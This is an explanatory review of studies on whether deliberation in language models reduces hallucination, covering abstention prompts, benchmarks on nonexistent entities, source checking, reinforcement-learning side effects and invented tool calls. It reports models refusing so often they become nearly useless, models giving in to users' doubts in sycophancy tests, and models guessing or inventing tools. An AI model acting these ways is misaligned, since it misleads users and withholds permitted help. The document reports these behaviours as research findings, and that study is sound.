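Kalai and colleagues argue that language models invent facts because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, an explanation that doesn't refer to speed. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so on a test that measures only accuracy, it scores higher than a model that always declines to answer.

If models invent facts because they answer too fast, more thinking should reduce false statements. But if they have learned to guess, the number of false statements should depend mainly on how willing they are to answer, and changing their instructions should affect that number even when the amount of thinking stays the same.

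With thinking on, Qwen3-8B got 30 percent of SimpleQA wrong when told to answer only if sure, and over 90 percent wrong when Zhao and colleagues removed that instruction. No change in the length of reasoning had as large an effect on any of the 14 models. A user can therefore prevent many false statements by inviting the model to decline, although the same instruction can make a model refuse so often that it is nearly useless, as happened with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

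Guessing alone can't explain why GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers after a few hundred tokens of thought, though. GPT-5 mini declined 37 percent of questions with thinking on, compared with 3 percent at the minimal setting, and neither prompt included an instruction to decline. Some deliberation seems to help a model detect that it lacks an answer, but the traces from gpt-oss-20b suggest that further deliberation can undo this benefit.

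### Questions about things that don't exist

When a question is about something that doesn't exist, the model has nothing to recall, so the only good response is to decline. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 names for nonexistent things by recombining parts of real names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models either whether the thing exists or about its meaning, date or place, which presupposes that it does. They counted any reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination.

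The table shows hallucination rates, in percent, on a subset of about a thousand invented technical terms. The first two rows show ordinary models, and DeepSeek-R1 32B is one of the R1-Distill models.

| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
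| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. That holds for most of the ordinary models they tested, but Gemma 3 12B, which isn't a reasoning model, hallucinated the most. The two reasoning models were also larger than the ordinary ones, and size may affect how often a model hallucinates. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters invented meanings for 51 percent of the terms, about twice the rate of the 8-billion version.

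On PhantomBench, more reasoning effort helped gpt-oss-20b on every type of question, whereas on SimpleQA it made the model worse. The difference may come from the prompts. The SimpleQA prompt told the model to answer only when sure, so at low effort it declined many questions, and longer reasoning led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. The PhantomBench questions had no such instruction, so the model already answered most of them at low effort, leaving more bad answers for further reasoning to prevent.

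The improvement may also be partly an artefact. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b often ran past the token limit, and Jung and Gonen counted only the replies that reached an answer, so the true rate may be higher.

The first column shows that the model often has enough information to decline to answer. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b accepted 4 percent of the terms as real when asked directly, but named a place for 73 percent when the question assumed that they existed. A user who suspects that a name is wrong would therefore do better to ask first whether the thing exists.

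These results probably carry over to obscure facts. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, models that abstained more on invented things also abstained more on rare real ones, with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common things.

### Current models

Newer models make far fewer factual errors. When Jackson and colleagues released their benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, and only three of the models they tested scored above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, which dropped questions that most models had come to answer easily.

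The table shows the leading models for which Artificial Analysis gives scores at more than one effort setting. "Xhigh" is the setting between high and max. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the approximate share of wrong answers. The older questions were different, so scores are comparable only within a model.

| Model | Questions | Effort | Net score | Right (%) | Wrong (%, approximate) |
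|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | max | 67 | 79 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | xhigh | 65 | 78 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | high | 64 | 77 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | older | max | 37 | 61 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | older | xhigh | 35 | 60 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | older | xhigh | 43 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | older | high | 44 | – | – |

At these settings, most increases in effort add about a point of accuracy in the Claude models here, with no visible increase in wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that more effort brought many more wrong answers. But the settings here are all high, and in the older models much of the change came between low and high effort.

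Readers should also check how a published "hallucination rate" is defined, because definitions differ. Zhao and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, while Artificial Analysis divides them by the questions the model didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort has a rate of about 12 percent by the first definition and about 57 percent by the second (12 wrong answers for every 21 questions it didn't get right). Weak models can also score well by the second definition. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that almost always declined or gave a partial answer when it didn't know.

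How often a model declines to answer still changes from one release to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 for approved users with fewer safeguards, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions asked without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Users who upgrade may therefore need to readjust the effort setting and the wording about abstention.

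## Having the model check statements before accepting them

In dual-process theory, slow thinking also checks the answers that fast thinking produces, which is how a person notices that "10 cents" is the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. If language models make these errors because they skip this check, they should judge statements more accurately when they reason first. The statements may come from someone else or from the model's own draft, and the model may or may not have a source to check them against.

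### Reading the source correctly

A model can't check a summary against its source if it misreads the source. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested how well models read supplied material, using small worlds in which a program tracks every fact. For each question, they fixed the true state of the world, the part shown to the model, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An answer that contradicts the true state counts as a hallucination, so nobody has to label the answers by hand.

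The worlds were gridworlds (simple game maps with rooms, doors and objects), chess positions, and records of command-line sessions. Some questions were about facts the model could read off directly, such as how many objects a room contains. Causal questions were about what an action would lead to. For example, a weight on a pressure plate opens a gate. In some levels the gate stays open for good, and in others it closes when the weight is removed, so the model has to apply the right rule.

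The table shows the percentage of wrong answers with thinking off and at medium effort.

| World and question type | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, directly visible | 2.8 → 1.1 | 3.7 → 1.7 | 0.3 → 0.4 |
| Gridworld, causal | 19.7 → 24.0 | 20.1 → 25.2 | 24.5 → 25.3 |
| Chess, directly visible | 33.3 → 10.7 | 28.0 → 22.7 | 47.3 → 0.0 |
| Chess, causal | 49.0 → 44.0 | 50.0 → 48.0 | 43.0 → 1.0 |
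| Command line, directly visible | 25.7 → 18.1 | – | 18.1 → 1.0 |
| Command line, causal | 10.4 → 9.4 | – | 6.6 → 0.9 |

Thinking reduced nearly every kind of error, but in the gridworlds it made both Claude models worse at causal questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that a question about something visible has a clear answer that the model can find by reading carefully. A causal question requires the model to imagine a series of future states, and a longer chain of thought gives it more chances to invent one.

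The benchmark's breakdown fits this hypothesis poorly. Six of the nine causal gridworld levels belong to a "hard" subset that many models failed. There, thinking slightly lowered the average error rate, from about 30 to 28 percent for Sonnet and from 31 to 29 percent for Opus. The overall increase must therefore come from the three levels that models found easier. If extra reasoning caused errors by giving the model room to invent states, errors should have risen at least as much on the harder levels. The chess results also count against the hypothesis as a general rule, because chess requires imagining future positions and thinking almost eliminated GPT-5.5's causal errors there.

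Written claims inside the world also misled models. In one gridworld level, a notice board correctly stated how the gates worked. Opus 4.6 without thinking got 42.0 percent of the questions wrong with the board and 28.4 percent without it. Thinking didn't help. With thinking, the error rates were 46.1 and 27.8 percent.

Models also had trouble recognising when the command-line record didn't contain the answer. GPT-5.5 handled 80.8 percent of such questions correctly with thinking off, 76.9 percent at medium effort and 84.3 percent at high effort. There were only about a hundred of these questions, so the differences amount to a few answers. On the other question types, medium effort raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points.

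### Judging an answer against its source

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, gave models a question, a passage and an answer, and asked whether the passage supported everything in the answer. An incomplete answer passed as long as it added nothing to what the passage said. Checking a summary against its source is the same task, although a summary usually makes more claims and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it.

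They ran each model with thinking on and off. The table shows results for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on six sets of questions. The last two columns show the share of hallucinated answers it caught while wrongly flagging at most 1 percent of the faithful ones.

| Question set | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Caught at 1% false alarms, off | Caught at 1% false alarms, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
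| FinanceBench | 60.2 | 89.5 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
| DROP | 54.7 | 80.4 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| CovidQA | 85.1 | 94.8 | 26.6 | 70.6 |
| HaluEval | 84.8 | 86.1 | 66.2 | 45.9 |
| PubMedQA | 89.6 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 23.6 |
| RAGTruth | 83.6 | 77.8 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| Average, weighted by size | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 |

The accuracy gains were largest on FinanceBench, which uses financial documents, and DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting and arithmetic over a passage. Without thinking, QwQ-32B did little better than chance on DROP. This fits the System 1 explanation well, because the check is a calculation, like 17 × 24.

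Thinking lowered accuracy on PubMedQA and RAGTruth. RAGTruth contains errors that models made naturally, whereas many benchmarks use planted errors. The published rates imply that about four in five of its answers are faithful, so a checker that accepted every answer would score roughly 80 percent, slightly more than QwQ-32B scored with thinking on. QwQ-32B's main fault was flagging faithful answers as unfaithful, which it did for 23 percent of them.

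False alarms matter because each one may trigger a rewrite of a good answer. Suppose a company has 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated answers and will accept at most 10 false alarms. The checker scores each answer by the probability it assigns to the verdict "fail", and the company sets the threshold so that only 10 faithful answers score above it. At the average rates in the table, QwQ-32B would then catch 518 hallucinated answers with thinking off and 392 with it on. If the company accepts 30 false alarms, the two settings are nearly level, at 616 and 620. At 50 false alarms, the model would catch 656 with thinking off and 691 with it on.

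Thinking is therefore a disadvantage only when the limit on false alarms is very strict, and the size of the disadvantage varies by model. At 1 percent false alarms, thinking cut the share of errors caught by a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model from 51.3 to 35.0 percent, but the share caught by K2-Think, another reasoning model, fell only from 54.4 to 53.3 percent.

To find the cause, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the model's current verdict. When a model wrongly flagged something, its confidence in that verdict had usually risen steadily as it reasoned. In one example from a parallel test on spotting unsafe requests, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless request rose from 9 to 99 percent. Because the model ends up just as close to certain about its mistakes as about its correct verdicts, no confidence threshold can separate them. The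 traces in which gpt-oss-20b reasoned its way to a wrong date show a similar build-up.

Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better than using either alone. On CovidQA, the average caught 79.2 percent of hallucinated answers at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked much worse than reading the probability. In the safety test with thinking off, the stated number caught 10.0 percent of unsafe items at the same false alarm rate, compared with 30.6 percent for the probability.

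### Judging a statement from memory

A model checking a statement without a source can rely only on the facts stored in its weights. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert errors into Wikipedia passages and other factual texts. One altered passage described the Israeli music duo Red Axes, formed in Tel Aviv in 2010, as a Norwegian duo formed in Reykjavik in 1985. Other models had to judge whether each text contained a hallucination, find the wrong words and correct them. They could also answer "uncertain", which earned half a mark.

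Half the texts were sound, so guessing would score 50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84 percent, but most of the 14 models scored between 50 and 70 percent. The models found it harder to locate and correct an error than to notice that there was one.

Qiu and colleagues also compared five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. The models were better at finding and correcting the planted errors with thinking on. One text contained the false statement that Samsung's television service worked with the webOS operating system. The model recalled in its trace that LG uses webOS and Samsung uses Tizen, and it flagged the error. In another case, the model avoided a false alarm by recalling who directed a film. These checks depend on the model having the right fact, and web search generally helped more than thinking did.

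In a separate test, every text described something that doesn't exist. Thinking made the Qwen3 models say "uncertain" less often and flag more of the texts. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as greater confidence, but it isn't clear that the greater confidence improved the models' checking, because a model that called every text false would get a perfect score.

Scores on the invented texts can be misleading. On the English ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93.2 percent of the time and flagged the rest, which gave it a score of 53.4. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, flagged about 95 percent and scored 95.9. But on the English test with real subjects, Gemini scored 84.9 percent and Qwen3-8B scored 53.8, barely above chance. Qwen3-8B probably did well on the invented texts because it tends to call things false.

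A model can also err by accepting too many statements as true. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half honest and half written to deceive, and asked whether each writer was lying. They worded the question three ways, which gave 4,800 judgements in total. They measured "truth-bias", the share of reviews that a model calls truthful. Because half the reviews were honest, a rate above 50 percent means the model called too many of them truthful.

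Truth-bias averaged 59.3 percent for three reasoning models and 71.0 percent for three ordinary ones from the same companies. Barkett and colleagues propose that reasoning models are less gullible because they "slow down". But two of the three pairs compare models that differ in much more than reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are the closest pair to compare, since R1 was trained from V3. R1, the reasoning model, called more reviews truthful under all three wordings: 92.5, 69.0 and 74.5 percent, against 60.0, 53.5 and 52.5 percent for V3. R1 was still slightly more accurate on average, 57 percent to 52, because V3 was close to guessing. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, caught only 7 percent of the deceptive reviews under the neutral wording, but 32 percent when told that half the reviews were deceptive.

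A low truth-bias doesn't make a model a good judge either. When the question raised the possibility of deception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called only 29 percent of the hotel reviews truthful and got 59.5 percent right. Hotel reviews contain very little that a reader can check, so the test mostly measures how well a model guesses from style.

### Checking one's own draft

Several methods have a model check its own answer before the user sees it. In self-refinement, the model writes a draft, criticises it, and rewrites it until it finds nothing more to fix. The same weights produce both the draft and the criticism, so the model may well approve a false date.

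Chain-of-verification is designed to make the check more independent of the draft. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its facts, answers each question separately, and then corrects the draft. If a draft biography says that a politician was born in Leeds, one question would be where the politician was born. If the model answers without seeing the draft, it can't copy "Leeds". The method helps only if the model answers short questions more reliably than it states the same facts in a longer text.

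System 2 Attention, named after Kahneman's term, edits the prompt instead of the draft. The model first rewrites the prompt without irrelevant details or the user's opinions, then answers the rewritten version. This should help when an opinion in the prompt would lead the model to a wrong answer. It's less clear that it would have helped Opus with the notice board, because the board was relevant and true.

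Self-refinement did not reliably improve accuracy when Cheng and colleagues tested it on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, with six sets of factual questions in English and Chinese. Compared with a direct answer, it raised accuracy in seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set, lowered it in four and made no difference in one. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, rose from 24.5 to 30.5 percent. On HaluEval-QA, a set of general factual questions, it fell from 35.6 to 28.2 percent. Qwen2's accuracy fell 7 points on one of the Chinese sets.

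When accuracy falls, the model must be replacing right answers with wrong ones more often than it corrects wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues think weaker models can't criticise their own work well enough for the method to work. Larger models may do better, but these tests don't cover them.

### Searching through possible answers

HaluSearch, Cheng and colleagues' version of System 2, is a Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. Each point in the tree is a sentence, and the branches below it are sentences that might come next. The search repeats four steps:

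1. **Select.** Starting from the question, the program moves down the tree to the most promising sentence s, the one with the highest UCT score:

   UCT(s) = V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the average score of the answers that pass through sentence s, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, and N(p) is the number of visits to the sentence before it. The constant w, set to 0.4, controls how much the search favours sentences it has rarely tried. The model then writes ten candidates for the next sentence and completes each one into a full answer five times. A scoring model rates every answer from 1 (no risk of hallucination) to 5 (very high risk), and the average becomes the candidate's value. The formula favours high values, so a low risk has to count as a high value. Finally, the program uses the new scores to update the averages of all the earlier sentences on the path.

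The search stops after 20 rounds or when a complete answer scores well enough. The program then follows the best-scoring path through the tree.

For example, suppose values range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The search has visited sentence A eight times, with an average value of 0.8, and sentence B twice, with an average of 0.6. Their parent has ten visits. A's score is 0.8 + 0.4 × √(2.30/8) = 1.01, and B's is 0.6 + 0.4 × √(2.30/2) = 1.03. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average, because two visits are weak evidence against B.

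In Cheng and colleagues' example, the question was whether unicorns were easily caught in medieval times. Some of the model's candidate sentences treated unicorns as real animals. The scorer gave a higher score to a sentence describing them as mythical, and the search continued from that sentence to the answer that unicorns don't exist.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with each method.

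| Method | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 35.6 | 24.5 | 3.0 |
| Chain of thought | 36.8 | 33.5 | 4.0 |
| Self-refinement | 28.2 | 30.5 | 5.0 |
| Best of 20 answers, chosen by a scorer | 37.8 | 43.5 | 5.5 |
| HaluSearch, GPT-4 as scorer | 45.4 | 47.5 | 8.5 |
| HaluSearch, trained Llama scorer | 42.6 | 45.5 | 7.5 |
| HaluSearch, trained Llama scorer that writes a critique first | 46.2 | 50.0 | 7.85 |

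HaluSearch did better than every other method on all three sets, but its gain on SimpleQA was only 5.5 points. A small model's weights probably lack most of the facts SimpleQA tests, so the search usually has no right answer to find. On TruthfulQA, choosing the best of 20 answers achieved most of the gain.

GPT-4 did the scoring for the main results, so those results don't show a model checking itself. GPT-4 contained far more information than Llama and could identify a correct answer even when Llama had reached it by luck, so it was an outside source of knowledge.

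The trained Llama scorers are closer to self-checking, and they did about as well. But they learned from the ratings of GPT-4, which was given the correct answers. Their training questions also came from HaluEval-QA and TruthfulQA, though not from the test portions. The gain on SimpleQA, which was not in the training data, is better evidence that the scorer learned something general, but it amounts to only a few questions.

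Writing a critique before the score raised accuracy on all three sets for both models, by as much as 10.5 points for Qwen2 on TruthfulQA. This suggests that a checker does better when it reasons before giving a verdict. The scorers with and without critiques also learned from different sets of examples, so the critique may not account for the whole difference.

The method takes a lot of computation. With ten candidates, five completions each and 20 rounds, one question can require 1,000 drafts, compared with 20 for the best-of-20 method. To save time, Cheng and colleagues use the model they trained to select which questions need slow thinking. During a search, they also use it at each sentence to choose between writing ten candidates and writing one.

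With the trained Llama scorer on HaluEval-QA, answering everything slowly took 53.3 seconds per question and got 42.6 percent right. Answering mostly in the fast mode took 25.4 seconds and got 37.6 percent right, only 2 points above a direct answer, so most of the benefit came from the slow mode. Cheng and colleagues report only accuracy, which counts a false statement the same as a refusal.

### When a person joins the check

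When a user doubts an answer and asks the model to reconsider, the model may give in whether or not the doubt is justified. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning generally makes models less likely to give in, and that it protects right answers more than wrong ones. Models still sometimes abandoned a correct answer, and some reasoning traces contained faulty arguments for agreeing with the user. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reasoning models shifted towards the user's view under pressure as much as other models did. Asking a neutral question in a new conversation is therefore safer than telling the model that it seems to be wrong.

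A person can also read the model's reasoning and look for mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well this works with 800 people. Each person saw a picture, a short story, a moral judgement and the reasoning behind it, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted an error in most of the reasoning traces.

People flagged 69 percent of the traces with a contradiction and 66 percent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 percent of those that skipped a necessary step. They also flagged 16 percent of the traces with no planted error. Models given the same task were also worst at catching skipped steps, which were the most common flaw in the reasoning that models wrote unprompted. Some participants may not have counted a skipped step as an "error", which would make skipped steps look harder to notice than they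 were.

Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", cut the odds that a reader would flag a trace by about 40% compared with neutral wording. People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error in the reasoning. Reviewers will therefore catch more errors if they look up the facts in a trace and ask what it leaves out before reading its conclusion.

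## Training a model to deliberate, and what it does to its errors

Developers can also change how a model deliberates by training it. Most reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This training makes models much better at mathematics, but its effect on factual accuracy is mixed, and some models made up more false claims after it.

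### How rewards produce long reasoning

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train a model to deliberate. Developers first fine-tune an ordinary model on examples of long reasoning, a stage called a cold start. They then run reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

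The model writes several attempts at each problem. In the simplest scheme, an attempt earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones. Nobody grades the individual steps, but if attempts that set up an equation or recheck a result succeed more often, those steps become more common and the traces grow longer.

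A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so better steps lead to better answers, but a question about a stranger's birthday doesn't contain the information needed to answer it. The scoring also gives "I don't know" the same zero as a false answer, so it rewards the guessing that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucination.

### OpenAI's o3 and PersonQA

The best-known warning came in April 2025, when OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts on people. The last row of the table is 100% minus both rates, assuming each rate is a share of all the questions.

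| PersonQA (%) | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Hallucinated | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Neither | 37 | 8 | 16 |

The newer o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, but it also got more questions right. For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and said that the cause needed more research. On SimpleQA, the gap in hallucination rates was much smaller, with 51 percent for o3 and 44 percent for o1.

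These results don't show that deliberation causes hallucination, because o1 is a reasoning model too. PersonQA is also hard for outsiders to assess. Willison (2025) noted at the time that OpenAI had apparently published no further details about it.

Later models show that the rise was not permanent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same general approach of training models to reason through reinforcement learning. Yet Astra's hallucination rate in OpenAI's tests was 4.2 percent, down from 12.2 percent, according to The Next Web (2026). These figures can't be compared with the PersonQA rates, which depend on a particular set of questions.

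### Three training routes

Yao and colleagues compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and grouped the reasoning models by how they were trained. Some had a cold start followed by reinforcement learning, some had reinforcement learning only, and some had only distillation, which means learning to imitate traces from a stronger model. The table shows accuracy before and after this training, in percent, for eight of the twelve pairs.

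| Route | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, then reinforcement | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Cold start, then reinforcement | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
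| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Distillation only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with the full procedure gained on both tests, and most of the others lost on at least one. But the researchers compared models that other people had released, so the models differed in training data and amount of training as well as in procedure. Only the Qwen3-32B comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same weights. The scores are accuracies, so they don't show whether a model gave a false answer, declined, or gave no answer.

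Some models did fail to answer. DeepMath-Zero, asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, repeated an invented quotation until it reached its length limit. Yao and colleagues found this kind of repetition in 17.8 percent of its wrong SimpleQA answers, compared with 5.6 percent for a model trained with the full procedure. In another 4.6 percent of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers, the final answer didn't match the trace. Together the two faults account for less than a quarter of its errors.

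When a model's trace and answer disagree, both can be wrong. When a distilled model was asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, it named Freddie Keppard in its trace and then answered Fred Hager. Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but Jelly Roll Morton founded the band.

The study also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Each question was asked ten times, and confidence was the share of replies that gave the most common answer. In a well-calibrated model, an answer given nine times out of ten is right about 90 percent of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in a model with the full procedure, but rose from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B. Users who repeat a question to see whether the answer is stable would therefore get a less reliable signal from Qwen3-14B.

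The researchers then tried to read the models' uncertainty from their internal states, and concluded that partial training had destroyed some of it. That evidence is doubtful because nine of the ten figures they report for this experiment are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests a copying error.

### A conflicting comparison

In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 did worse than V3 on TruthfulQA (45.2 percent against 53.0), on HaluEval-QA (51.8 against 70.6) and on HalluQA, a Chinese test (51.1 against 59.1). Yao and colleagues had found R1 better than V3 on both of their tests, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. One possible reason for the difference is that those two tests require the model to state a fact, while TruthfulQA has questions that invite misconceptions and HaluEval-QA has the model judge two proposed answers.

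The largest drops are hard to interpret. On HaluEval-QA, random guessing would score about 50 percent, but the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored 11.6 percent. A model that only lacked the facts would score near 50, so many of R1-Distill's replies probably contained no usable choice. The drops also weren't universal, since OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests.

Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval-QA items that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false reasoning steps. They chose only cases that R1 got wrong, so the sample can't show how often R1's reasoning corrected a mistake.

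Their theoretical explanation has three parts, all about rewards of 1 or 0 for the final answer:

- If the model answers correctly with a small probability p, most attempts give no learning signal and a few give a large one. Li and Ng say that the variance of the signal is then very high. Their own formula makes it proportional to p(1 − p), which is small when p is small. What grows is the noise relative to the average signal, which is √((1 − p)/p), or about 10 when p is 1 percent.
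- To find rare right answers, the model has to keep trying varied ones, and many of those are false.
- A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing pushes it to change.

These arguments help explain why training may fail to remove an error, but not why training on mathematics would make a model worse at recalling facts it could already recall.

### Inventing tools

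Models that act as agents can also invent tools. A tool is an outside function, such as a clock or a search engine, that a model can call. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools and then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say the task was impossible.

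Researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, one with a written reasoning step and one without. The table shows how often each version invented or misused a tool, and its score on the training task.

| Version | No tool (%) | Irrelevant tool (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
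| Trained to think, then call tools | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning step, because the data, rewards and settings were the same. But the version that reasoned also learned the task much better. A model that has learned to call tools better may be more likely to call them when it shouldn't, whether or not it reasons. The test may also encourage such calls, since its prompt told reasoning models given an irrelevant tool to think and then call functions.

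Training on school mathematics, with no tools involved, also raised the rate of invented tools. That is better evidence of a general side effect.

Switching on reasoning in an unchanged model had a smaller effect. When Qwen3-8B had an irrelevant tool, its error rate rose from 36.2 to 56.8 percent, an increase of about 61 of the 296 requests. In the other three comparisons, the increase was between 4 and 12 requests, which could be due to chance.

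The researchers tried two fixes on the model that thought first. Telling it not to use tools it didn't have lowered the first error rate only from 90.2 to 87.5 percent. They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred reply admitted that a tool was missing, or used the tool if there was one. DPO cut the two error rates to 55.8 and 71.4 percent, still above the model's original rates, and lowered the task score from 0.45 to 0.34.

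### Rewarding each true step

If scoring only the final answer is the problem, one remedy is to score the steps as well. Li and Ng do this with questions that come with Wikipedia passages. A small checking model compares each sentence of the trace with the passages and gives it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait". For a trace of N sentences,

reward = answer score + (sum of sentence scores) / N.

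Suppose the answer is right and the trace has four sentences, of which two are supported, one is neutral and one is false. The reward is 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1.25. GRPO then turns the group's rewards into an advantage A for each attempt.

In ordinary GRPO every token in the attempt would receive A. Li and Ng change it sentence by sentence:

- Tokens in a supported sentence receive |A|.
- Tokens in a contradicted sentence receive −|A|.
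- Tokens in a neutral sentence keep A.

Training therefore makes false sentences less likely even when they led to the right answer, and true sentences more likely even when the answer was wrong. However, a model could also earn credit for true but useless remarks, because an attempt with a wrong answer and only true sentences gets a reward of 0 + 1 = 1, the same as a right answer with only neutral sentences.

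Li and Ng trained three small models on 2,000 of these questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the models' percentage scores before and after training.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
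| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Some of this gain would have come from any reinforcement learning on the same data, so the researchers also trained the first model once with answer rewards alone and once with sentence scores in the reward but no change to individual tokens. The full method beat both versions on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, a mathematics test. Using more than 2,000 factual questions did not further improve results on HaluEval-QA.

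The model needs the passages only during training, but someone has to supply them for every factual question. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes this dependence on outside knowledge as a general limit of such methods. It also discusses a simpler remedy, TruthRL, which rewards right answers, false answers and admissions of uncertainty differently, so that abstaining can earn a higher reward than a doubtful guess.

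### Using the direct answer as a reference

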